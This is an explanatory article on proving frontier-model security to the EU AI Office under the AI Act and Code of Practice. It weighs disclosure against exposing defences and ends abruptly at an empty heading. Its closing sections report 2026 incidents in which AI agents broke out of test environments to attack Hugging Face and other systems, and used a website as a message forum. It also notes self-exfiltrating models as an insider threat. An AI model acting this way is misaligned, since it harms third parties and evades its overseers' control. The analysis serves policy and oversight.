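# How AI Developers Can Prove Frontier Model Security to the EU AI Office Without Exposing Their Defences

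## The duty to secure a frontier model and the difficulty of proving it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly concerns AI products, but one chapter covers general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, on which companies build many different products. Under Article 55, a company that places one of the most capable of these models on the EU market must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (point 1(d)) for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not settle how a company shows that it has met the cybersecurity duty, and a convincing demonstration would also be useful to anyone planning to steal the model.

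### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread widely through the market or society. The Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers), according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act after the changes of July 2026. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

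The group is small for now. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers these models, assumed 5 to 15 providers but warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The AI Office is the supervisor. The Act defines it as a function of the European Commission, not a separate agency, and any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

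The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, and can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. This dividing line is odd for security, because a provider may well keep old and new models on the same servers, behind the same defences.

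### What "adequate" means

The duty in Article 55(1)(d) depends largely on the word "adequate", which the article does not define. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, gives some guidance. Under it, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft, and they can protect themselves by securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Controls should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", but the recital does not specify which attackers they must withstand.

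Defences that stop a criminal looking for quick money may do nothing against an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, and defines five levels of security. Under this approach, a regulator can check whether security is "adequate" once somebody has named the attacker. The Code of Practice leaves that choice to the provider, who makes it in a statement called the Security Goal.

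The Code is the Commission's main answer to the vagueness of the law. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The day before the duties began, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

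The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical norm that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request) is published. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company following it also complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the protection when it wrote that the Code offers this presumption. A company that follows the Code has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office may still find its case too weak. Someone also has to check whether signatories follow the Code.

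A provider that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. If Meta, a non-signatory, places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, there will be no agreed format for its proof, and Article 55 does not indicate whether Meta would hand over more or less detail than a signatory.

### Why nobody can reverse a theft

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. RAND explained in 2024 that weights attract thieves because they are the product of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and stealing them gives direct access to the result. A thief with a copy can run the model on his own machines, where the developer cannot monitor him or ban his account, and can retrain it to drop its refusals.

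A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a company changes a leaked password or a bank cancels cards whose numbers have leaked. The copy keeps working whatever the developer does to the original. The police may seize a server, but nobody can show that no second copy exists. The developer may not discover the theft. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noted in its 2024 coverage of the RAND report that a skilled intruder can get in, copy the file and leave without altering the original.

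The AI Office cannot rely on a developer's record to judge its security. Ten years without an accident is some evidence that a factory is safe, but ten years without a known theft of weights could mean that the defences are good, that nobody attempted a theft, or that a theft went undetected. Nor can the AI Office wait for a theft to reveal weak defences, because a theft cannot be undone. It therefore has to assess the defences in advance, which requires knowing what they are.

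The AI Office can check a provider's security in several ways. Documents such as policies, network diagrams and lists of who may access the weights are the cheapest evidence, but they show what the provider intends and only sometimes what it does. In a security audit, an outside firm with no financial or managerial tie to the provider compares the provider's practice with a standard, and can then sign an attestation that leaves out the details. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, and the testers report every method that worked. A red-team exercise imitates a particular kind of attacker, often targeting staff and buildings as well as software, and shows whether the defenders noticed. Incident records show how the defences performed against real attacks, but only those that somebody detected.

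Finally, officials can inspect for themselves and take no files away, but even this can expose sensitive information. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of the methods and know-how behind a model, as distinct from its weights.

### The disclosure paradox

If the AI Office asks a provider how it prevents employees from copying the weights, a reply that it has strict access controls is not evidence of good security, because a company with poor controls would say the same. A useful reply is one that a badly defended company could not truthfully give. It would state how many people can reach the weights, who approves a copy, what software blocks bulk transfers, what the last test found and which of those findings remain unfixed.

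Attackers want these same facts. Before an intrusion, they normally spend weeks or months on reconnaissance, working out which systems exist, who runs them and where the alarms are, and every probe may give them away. With a good description of the defences, they avoid much of that time and risk, and learn which routes to skip.

The paradox is that most of the details which would let a regulator tell strong defences from weak ones would also help an attacker choose a route. The overlap is incomplete, so developers have some room to prove their security without exposing their defences. For example, the exact rack where a company keeps its encryption keys is useful to an attacker but adds little to a regulator's judgement. An auditor's attestation is almost useless to an attacker, but it gives the regulator some assurance if the regulator trusts the auditor.

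In the opening recitals of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories accept that the detail in their documentation should be proportionate to the risk. This is sensible supervision, but it makes the problem worse because the most dangerous models, which are presumably the ones most worth stealing, call for the most detailed documentation.

A second difficulty is that the AI Office may hold a file from every provider it supervises, while each provider holds only its own. An attacker who breaks into the AI Office can read about all of them after one intrusion, and if he wants any frontier model rather than a particular one, he can look for the weakest provider. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten providers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of having a gap this attacker could use, and that each file reveals the gap if there is one. Stealing one file would give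 him a way in with probability 20 per cent, while stealing all ten would give him at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

In practice, security gaps are correlated across providers, because providers buy the same chips and rent from the same few cloud companies. This lowers the chance of finding a gap in at least one provider, but a single flaw may open several companies at once.

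The archive may also grow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so the archive will hold documents about products as well as models. The confidentiality duties of Article 78 cover what the AI Office obtains under Article 55, but a legal duty does not keep intruders out. How serious the risk is depends on how much the AI Office stores. If its staff read reports on the provider's premises and kept only the conclusions, the archive would be a much less attractive target.

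### Kerckhoffs's principle

An old argument holds that disclosing a defence should not weaken it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will. Modern cryptography works this way. The AES cipher, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has been public for a quarter of a century, and the main reason to trust it is that so many experts have tried and failed to break it.

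Applied to AI developers, the argument implies that a provider afraid to show its security file is admitting that its security is bad. It also implies that a provider with sound defences can show the AI Office everything, and that a leak would be embarrassing at worst.

A provider can disclose part of its security file with almost no loss of security, including which cipher protects the stored weights, how long the keys are and what kind of hardware holds them. It can also disclose some rules about staff. If two employees must approve every copy of the weights, a spy who knows the rule still has to corrupt two employees. When a provider calls this sort of information too sensitive to share, the AI Office has reason to be suspicious.

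The argument is weaker outside cryptography because most defences don't depend on a key, a small secret that the owner can replace in minutes. Detection rules are the clearest case. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and an alarm sounds whenever a server sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, an intruder who does not know the limit will probably trip it. One who knows it can send 9 gigabytes a day and finish in 112 days, or in 12 days if he controls ten servers. A better rule would add up transfers over months and across machines, and Kerckhoffs's followers would say that the provider should have had that rule from the start. But every alarm needs a threshold, because one that reacted to everything would be useless, and knowing the threshold always helps an intruder stay under it.

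Disclosing known gaps is worse. Every large organisation has flaws that it has found but not yet repaired, and attackers can exploit a list of them until the repairs are done. Details of staff routines, such as who works the night shift or how the help desk resets a lost login, help an attacker impersonate an employee. An attacker who learns where a company keeps its keys knows where to break in.

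The harm from a leaked file also depends on who gets it. A capable intelligence service can probably discover much of what the file contains without it, by recruiting an employee or by patient probing, so the leak saves the service time without changing what it can do. A moderately skilled criminal group may gain far more, because the file makes up for skill the group lacks. Such a group is less likely to break into the regulator's archive, but it could buy the file or be given it by whoever took it.

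Kerckhoffs's demand that the key be easy to change suggests roughly sorting the contents of a security file by how quickly the provider could change them. A provider can replace an encryption key in minutes and reset an alarm threshold within days. Repairing a flaw may take weeks or months, staff habits change slowly, and a data centre is very hard to move. A provider has the strongest case for keeping a detail out of the regulator's files when it could not change that detail quickly after a leak. A list of unrepaired flaws is far less dangerous a year later if the provider has repaired them by then.

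## What the Code of Practice requires providers to tell the AI Office about security

Under Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must protect their models against theft, and under Commitment 7 they must report to the AI Office how they do so. They send some evidence of this protection to the AI Office unprompted before a release, keep some until the AI Office asks for it, and publish a shortened version. The harm from a leak at the AI Office depends largely on which details signatories have sent there.

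The chapter that the European Commission published exempts a systemic-risk model from Commitment 6 if at least one model with publicly downloadable weights is more capable, presumably because a thief would download the better one instead. The chapter gives no test for deciding which of two models is more capable. Article 55 does not include this exemption, so a signatory that relies on it is also relying on the Code's reading of the law.

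### Naming the attackers

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines its Security Goal by naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, because under the glossary a list that follows the word "including" is a minimum. It must also take account of what the signatory's models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

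The glossary defines the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Over five months, the budget comes to at most EUR 20,000 per person per month, enough for a competent criminal team but not for much specialist equipment. The definition closely follows one of the attacker categories in RAND's 2024 report. RAND's next category up is about a hundred people with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state.

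The definition of insider threats has no such ceiling. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy themselves to outside systems. An intelligence service that recruits an employee therefore seems to fall within the minimum goal, while the same service breaking in from outside does so only if the provider "expects" it. The developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to claim that it expects no interest from states, but it decides for itself what it expects, and admitting the threat commits it to much more expensive defences.

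Providers can disclose a Security Goal with little risk to their security. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, gives a one-line example in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The developer must reach RAND's security level SL3, which METR glosses as preventing theft by "most malicious attackers", before developing a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that the sample measures may not be sufficient for the risk. The goal still gives the AI Office a standard to judge by, and it reveals almost nothing to a thief because RAND's levels are public.

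Developers disclose varying amounts about their security. The Future of Life Institute compared the safety policies that companies had published by autumn 2025 with the Code. Anthropic's policy at the time named the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covered and those it did not. Google DeepMind's policy referred to RAND's security levels but didn't list measures for reaching them, on the grounds that the company expected the measures to "evolve substantially". The institute found no public policy from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Naming the excluded attackers carries a small risk because they learn that the defences weren't designed with them in mind, but a capable intelligence service would probably have guessed this.

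### The listed defences and the right to replace them

Under Measure 6.2, a signatory must put in place defences that meet its security goal, including those in Appendix 4. The entries in the appendix pair an objective with a method, such as accounting for every copy of the weights by keeping a secure internal registry. A signatory may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, and it may phase the defences in as its models become more capable.

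Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary corporate security, such as multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives and regular software updates. Appendix 4.2 covers the weights. Besides keeping the registry, a signatory sets alerts for copying to devices it does not manage and restricts physical access to data centres. It encrypts stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keeps the keys on a tamper-resistant chip, and decrypts the weights only into non-persistent memory. Where appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, in which a chip isolates the data from the rest of the machine and uses remote attestation to prove what software it is running.

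Appendix 4.3 covers software and people with access to weights in use. The signatory explicitly authorises each of them, rechecks the list at least every six months and limits how much data an interface can send out. Appendix 4.4 covers insiders. The signatory runs background checks, trains staff to spot and report threats, isolates models so they cannot copy themselves out, and checks training data for signs of tampering.

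Because the appendix is public, a thief can assume that a signatory has most of these defences. An attacker learns more from a report that describes a replacement, such as one explaining that a provider keeps its keys somewhere other than the recommended chip, and where. The AI Office needs the same explanation to tell a sensible adaptation from a missing defence.

### Testing the defences

Appendix 4.5 is the part of the Code closest to proof, because it covers how a signatory checks that its defences work. The methods include:

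- regular security reviews by an independent external party;
- frequent red-teaming, to test network and physical access;
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in public-facing systems;
- periodic integrity tests of staff, for instance a staged offer of money for access;
- software that detects intruders, and a security team that responds to its alerts.

The Code attaches two conditions to outside security reviews. Signatories use them to validate their defences "if internal expertise is inadequate", and arrange them "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The provider initially judges whether each condition is met. The largest developers, whose weights are among the most valuable, also have the strongest security teams, so they can most easily claim that they don't need an outside reviewer. But a team's skill is a poor reason to skip the review, because the AI Office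 needs an opinion from someone the provider does not control.

The glossary narrows the qualifier "as appropriate" by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A signatory that skips a review because it is expensive or awkward has not met that definition. The red-teaming entry has the same qualifier but does not require outsiders, so a company's own employees may act as the attackers. The Code also gives no number for "frequent" or "regular".

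The glossary also defines "independent external". The reviewer must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and the glossary mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this. The glossary sets no threshold for dependence, but a firm that takes a fee for one review among many probably passes. A small firm that earns half its income from the developer it reviews probably fails, as would a cloud company that relies on the developer as a major customer.

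### What goes into the Model Report

Before its first Model Report, a signatory gives the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy on how it manages risk. The Framework describes in outline the signatory's current and planned defences, including those it would add once its models reached a higher tier of risk. The signatory must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days after that. Since the notification is due within two weeks, the AI Office should have an outline of a new provider's defences within about seven weeks after its model crosses the computing threshold.

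The Model Report contains the fuller account. Under Measure 7.3, point (3), the signatory describes its Security Goal and all the defences it has implemented. It explains how these defences meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report, and justifies any replacement for a method in Appendix 4. Under point (4), it also gives a high-level description of new or materially updated defences planned for the next six months.

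How much detail this requires is debatable. The Framework needs only a "high-level description", while Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep a "detailed description" of other matters, but neither adjective appears in point (3). The natural reading is that the AI Office should get more than an outline of the defences but less than a technical manual. A provider that only copied out the headings of Appendix 4 would have trouble explaining how its defences meet its goal.

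The Code requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safety mitigations (measures that keep the model from doing harm, such as filters and refusal training), but not of their security mitigations. This protects the provider, because a thief who stole the reports would not find a section on known weaknesses in them. But the AI Office then learns about weaknesses only if the provider volunteers them, an outside reviewer mentions them, or it asks. Leaving out a list of unrepaired flaws is defensible, but the AI Office still has no routine way of learning how many flaws exist or how quickly the provider repairs them, and the provider could report both figures without describing any flaw.

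A signatory also updates the report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it sends an update at least every six months unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed. A changelog explains each revision. Over several years, the changelogs would show the AI Office how a provider responds to problems, but a thief could also use them to see which problems recur. Small and medium-sized companies may shorten the report to fit their capacity.

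### Reports by outsiders

Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to attach "any available reports" from independent security reviews to its Model Report. A signatory that commissioned no review has nothing to attach and does not have to explain why. It must, however, justify the absence of outside evaluators if none helped test what the model can do.

Existing confidentiality obligations and the reviewer's control over publishing its findings also take precedence over the duty. A reviewer might reasonably insist on secrecy, because its report describes weaknesses and its methods are valuable to competitors. But a provider could also sign a contract that forbids it to share the report with regulators, and later cite that contract to the AI Office as a reason to withhold it. The AI Office could still try to obtain the report through a formal request for information.

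The Code's rules for outside evaluators offer a better way to handle such documents. These evaluators may send information about the access and resources they had directly to the AI Office, at the same time as the signatory sends the Model Report. The Code gives security reviewers no equivalent route. If it did, a reviewer could send the AI Office a short attestation that it had tested the defences against the Security Goal and leave its full report with the provider. The AI Office would then have an opinion that the provider could not edit, without creating another copy of the findings that could be stolen.

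### Delivery, redaction and delay

Under Measure 7.7, the provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider may not redact anything unless a national security law that applies to it requires this. It therefore cannot redact a passage to protect trade secrets or because the passage would help thieves. But the provider writes the report and chooses how much detail to include, so it can leave out details such as a server's address.

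The European Commission gives two examples of how access could work: a publicly accessible link or a "sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office". A public link would suit a report that contains nothing sensitive. The safety of any other report depends on the channel and on how the report is handled afterwards, which the confidentiality rules govern. Because the link and the channel are only examples, the text seems to allow arrangements in which officials read a report without keeping a copy.

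A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim report giving its reasons for releasing the model and any material changes in the risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the security description, so the model can be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office reads how the provider is protecting it.

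There is a longer gap before release. A company may train a model and use it internally for months before selling it, and the weights are worth stealing throughout that time. Commitment 6 applies during development, but the Model Report is not due until the model reaches the market, so until then the AI Office may have only the Framework's high-level description. The gap matters less if the company already sells an earlier model, because that model's report probably describes the same servers.

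### What stays with the provider and what the public sees

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations up to date, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The list does not include security mitigations. This could be an oversight, but the effect is sensible, because the Code does not require providers to create a detailed, regularly updated description of every defence, which would be very valuable to an attacker.

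The AI Office can still ask about security. Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk mitigation, which includes security under the glossary. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. If they store it separately, an intruder in the provider's network would have to gather the pieces. But the AI Office would then receive an account compiled on request, possibly months after the events, which is weaker evidence than a log kept at the time.

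The Code handles some other sensitive information in the same way. Under its Transparency chapter, reproduced on the unofficial website *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), providers fill in a documentation form for each model. The AI Office sees what is on the form only after making a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. Security descriptions in the Model Report are not protected in this way, although they may well be more useful to a thief than much of what is on the form.

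The public receives the least information. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Framework and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the defences, but the signatory may remove anything that would weaken its defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not permit removals for security in the version for the AI Office, which makes sense only if the AI Office can keep its copy secret.

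### One defence at four levels of detail

A provider could, for example, describe the registry of weights in Appendix 4.2 at different levels of detail, and the level it chooses affects how useful the description is to a regulator and to a thief.

| Level of detail | What the provider hands over | What the AI Office could conclude | What a thief would gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare claim | A statement that it keeps a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights | The provider claims to follow the Code; one with no registry could write the same | Nothing, since the Code is public |
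| Design | What counts as a copy, who approves new copies, how they enter the registry, how often a scan looks for strays | Whether the registry could work, and which copies it would miss | Its blind spots, such as a month between scans |
| Records that it operates | A year of scan results with code names for locations: copies found, copies missing from the registry, days until staff dealt with them | Whether the registry works in practice and staff fix errors | A rough idea of how long a stray copy survives |
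| Exact configuration | Server names, network addresses, storage accounts, administrators' names, alert settings | Little more, unless officials can compare it with the machines | A list of targets, and of people to bribe or impersonate |

A design description can reveal serious security gaps. A large model exists as many files, including backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions that run on cheaper machines, and copies at cloud companies. If a provider's registry omits the compressed versions, an official can spot this from a one-page description. The omission is serious because a thief might be satisfied with a compressed version. Disclosure has a real drawback, since a thief who read the same page would learn to look for compressed copies, although an experienced one would probably look for them anyway.

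Records can show whether the design works, but officials have to ask for the right ones. Suppose the registry has 400 entries and the AI Office checks 59 at random. If 5 per cent of the entries were wrong, it would have a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.951. But this test cannot find unregistered copies, which are the main danger. If one of the company's 20,000 storage devices held a stray copy, a random sample of 59 devices would include it about 0.3 per cent of the time. Only a scan of every device can find it reliably, so the scan history is more useful to the AI Office than the registry.

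The scan may also miss stray copies, so a year of clean results would not prove that there were none. An outside reviewer could test this by planting dummy files that look like weights and counting how many the scan finds. A scan that catches only half of all stray copies would find five out of five dummies about 3 per cent of the time. The AI Office could receive the score and the dates without learning where the dummies were, so a thief who stole the result would learn mainly that the scan works.

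Disclosing exact configurations gives officials the least assurance for the risk it creates. Officials cannot tell from a written list of servers whether the list is complete or whether the settings are in use. The same details would save a thief weeks of searching, and the provider could not quickly move the weights after a leak.

The Code comes closest to requiring providers to disclose the design of their defences. Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must describe the defence and explain how it serves the Security Goal, so a bare claim is not enough. The Model Report does not have to include operating records, though the AI Office could request them under Measure 10.1, and an attached security review might summarise them. The Code does not require exact configuration.

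### Who decides what is adequate

The main weakness of the scheme is that the provider sets the standard it is judged against. Under Measure 6.1 it names the attackers it will defend against, and under Measure 4.1 it defines the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Commitment 6 ties adequate security to those criteria. A provider with a low goal can meet it with modest defences and truthfully report that it has done so.

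The Code also sets no number for how well defences must work against the attackers it names. Suppose two providers both aim to stop the ten-person team in the glossary, and the first would defeat nine out of ten of the team's attempts and the second five out of ten. If each faces four independent attempts, the first has about a 34 per cent chance of losing its weights and the second about a 94 per cent chance. Both could write that their defences protect against this attacker, and the Model Report has no field that would show the difference.

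One reason to leave the number out is that nobody can measure the success rate of attacks that have not happened, so providers would have to invent a figure that would add little to a description. Another is that fixed technical requirements would age quickly, which was Google's reason for not listing measures. But the Code already describes the attacker by headcount, period and budget, and it could treat testing the same way. A rule that a team of that size must attempt a break-in every year, with a set number of weeks and a set budget, would let the AI Office compare results across providers without anyone having to estimate a probability.

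The AI Office does not have to accept a provider's choices. The objectives that Zacherl reproduces say that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. A signatory must also justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risks are acceptable, and give the conditions under which that justification would fail. If a provider leaves state attackers out of its security goal, the AI Office can ask why it does not expect them. But the provider gives its explanation first, and officials who disagree have no figure in the Code to cite.

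Guidance could fill the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) reserves the AI Office's right to issue it and promises a review of the Code at least every two years. The FAQ gives the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example of what may take signatories time to implement. Signatories that fall short immediately after signing will not necessarily have broken their commitments, and the AI Office will treat them as acting in good faith and help them adhere. This was reasonable in 2025, but the FAQ sets no end date for the leniency, so a weak defence in an early Model Report could be either a breach or unfinished work.

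The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, gives a more detailed reading of another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, takes account of the principle that a rule should have practical effect, and ends with a checklist for defining responsibilities. The same method, applied to Appendix 4.5, would count against reading "if internal expertise is inadequate" so broadly that no large developer ever needs an outside review. The study also covers assurance, the responsibility for telling the board whether the company's mitigations are adequate. The AI Office could ask to see what the board was told about security.

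The signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, covers the meeting of 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can help providers assess risk. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks, which generally let a developer accept a risk because other available models already pose it. Neither topic is about guarding weights, but Commitment 6 applies the same logic as these clauses when it exempts models that are weaker than a freely downloadable one.

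### Providers that have not signed

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, which makes Appendix 4 the benchmark even for a provider that refused to sign. For the registry, the company might say that it keeps no central list of copies but achieves the same objective by storing the weights in a single system that blocks copying.

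Signing also affects how much a provider has to disclose. The Commission expects that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply and will typically need more detail. A non-signatory is therefore likely to end up with more of its sensitive security information in the AI Office's files. The gap analysis is also sensitive, because it lists where the company departs from a published set of defences. The list does little harm where the company's replacements are good, but a thief could use it to find the weak ones.

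## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the AI Office's first information requests

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have contained them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, worried about its own data. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. The company said so publicly on 21 July.

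Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company had reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's incident, and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems.

In these cases the models attacked outsiders, but the incidents are still relevant to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 because the Code counts AI models that copy themselves to outside systems as insider threats. A company that takes a week to notice its agents attacking outsiders may also be slow to notice a model sending out its own weights, although it may monitor the weights with separate alarms.

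### What the companies reported, and when

Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Counting from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, and it seems to have met that deadline. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of finding the evidence. This first contact could have been anything from a telephone call to a full initial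 report. Anthropic's report was late if its reviewers recognised the first breach more than five days before the company told the Commission, even though the Commission heard before the public did.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of an incident, so slow detection never makes a report late. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in, and none of that week counts towards the deadline. A punctual report is therefore weak evidence of good monitoring. The AI Office learns more from the gap between when an incident began and when the company noticed it.

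OpenAI did not formally report some incidents. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesman on RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. The company had also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

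The Act gives some support to a narrow reading because it defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company counts only if the damage is serious enough. The Code mentions cybersecurity breaches by name, so a signatory such as OpenAI has a clearer duty than a company that has not signed.

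### Whether the duty covers models under test

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. By 7 September, MLex (2026) was reporting that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thought the exemption probably put the attack outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents might not be covered. According to a Euronews account relayed by Hardwareluxx, a Commission representative said the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

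The duty to report may be easier to establish in OpenAI's case than in the next one. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe. But only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The rest ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Had the prototype acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have rested almost entirely on what the agents did outside the test. A provider that reads the exemption broadly could then stay silent about its unreleased models, which are often its most capable and the ones a thief would most want.

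### Incident reports as security evidence

An incident report is stronger evidence when officials can check it against someone else's record of the same events, as they can with the reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders and published its findings on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own. Forlini found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical. Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's account was almost all text, with a timeline at the end.

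A theft of weights would rarely offer this check. The traces would be on the systems of the provider or its cloud company, and the AI Office would depend on what the provider had logged and chose to report. In one of the Code's opening recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories accept that they need to keep records beforehand, because the information that explains an incident is often scattered and may be gone by the time anyone notices the incident. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

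A leaked report does the most harm before the provider has fixed the vulnerability the attack exploited. Because the deadlines are staged, the initial report can give the model, the dates and the victim and state whether the attack is continuing, and a later one can explain how the attack worked once the provider has fixed the vulnerability. The AI Office could accept that order without losing much, since it can do little with the technical details in the first week.

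### The METR and Redwood investigation

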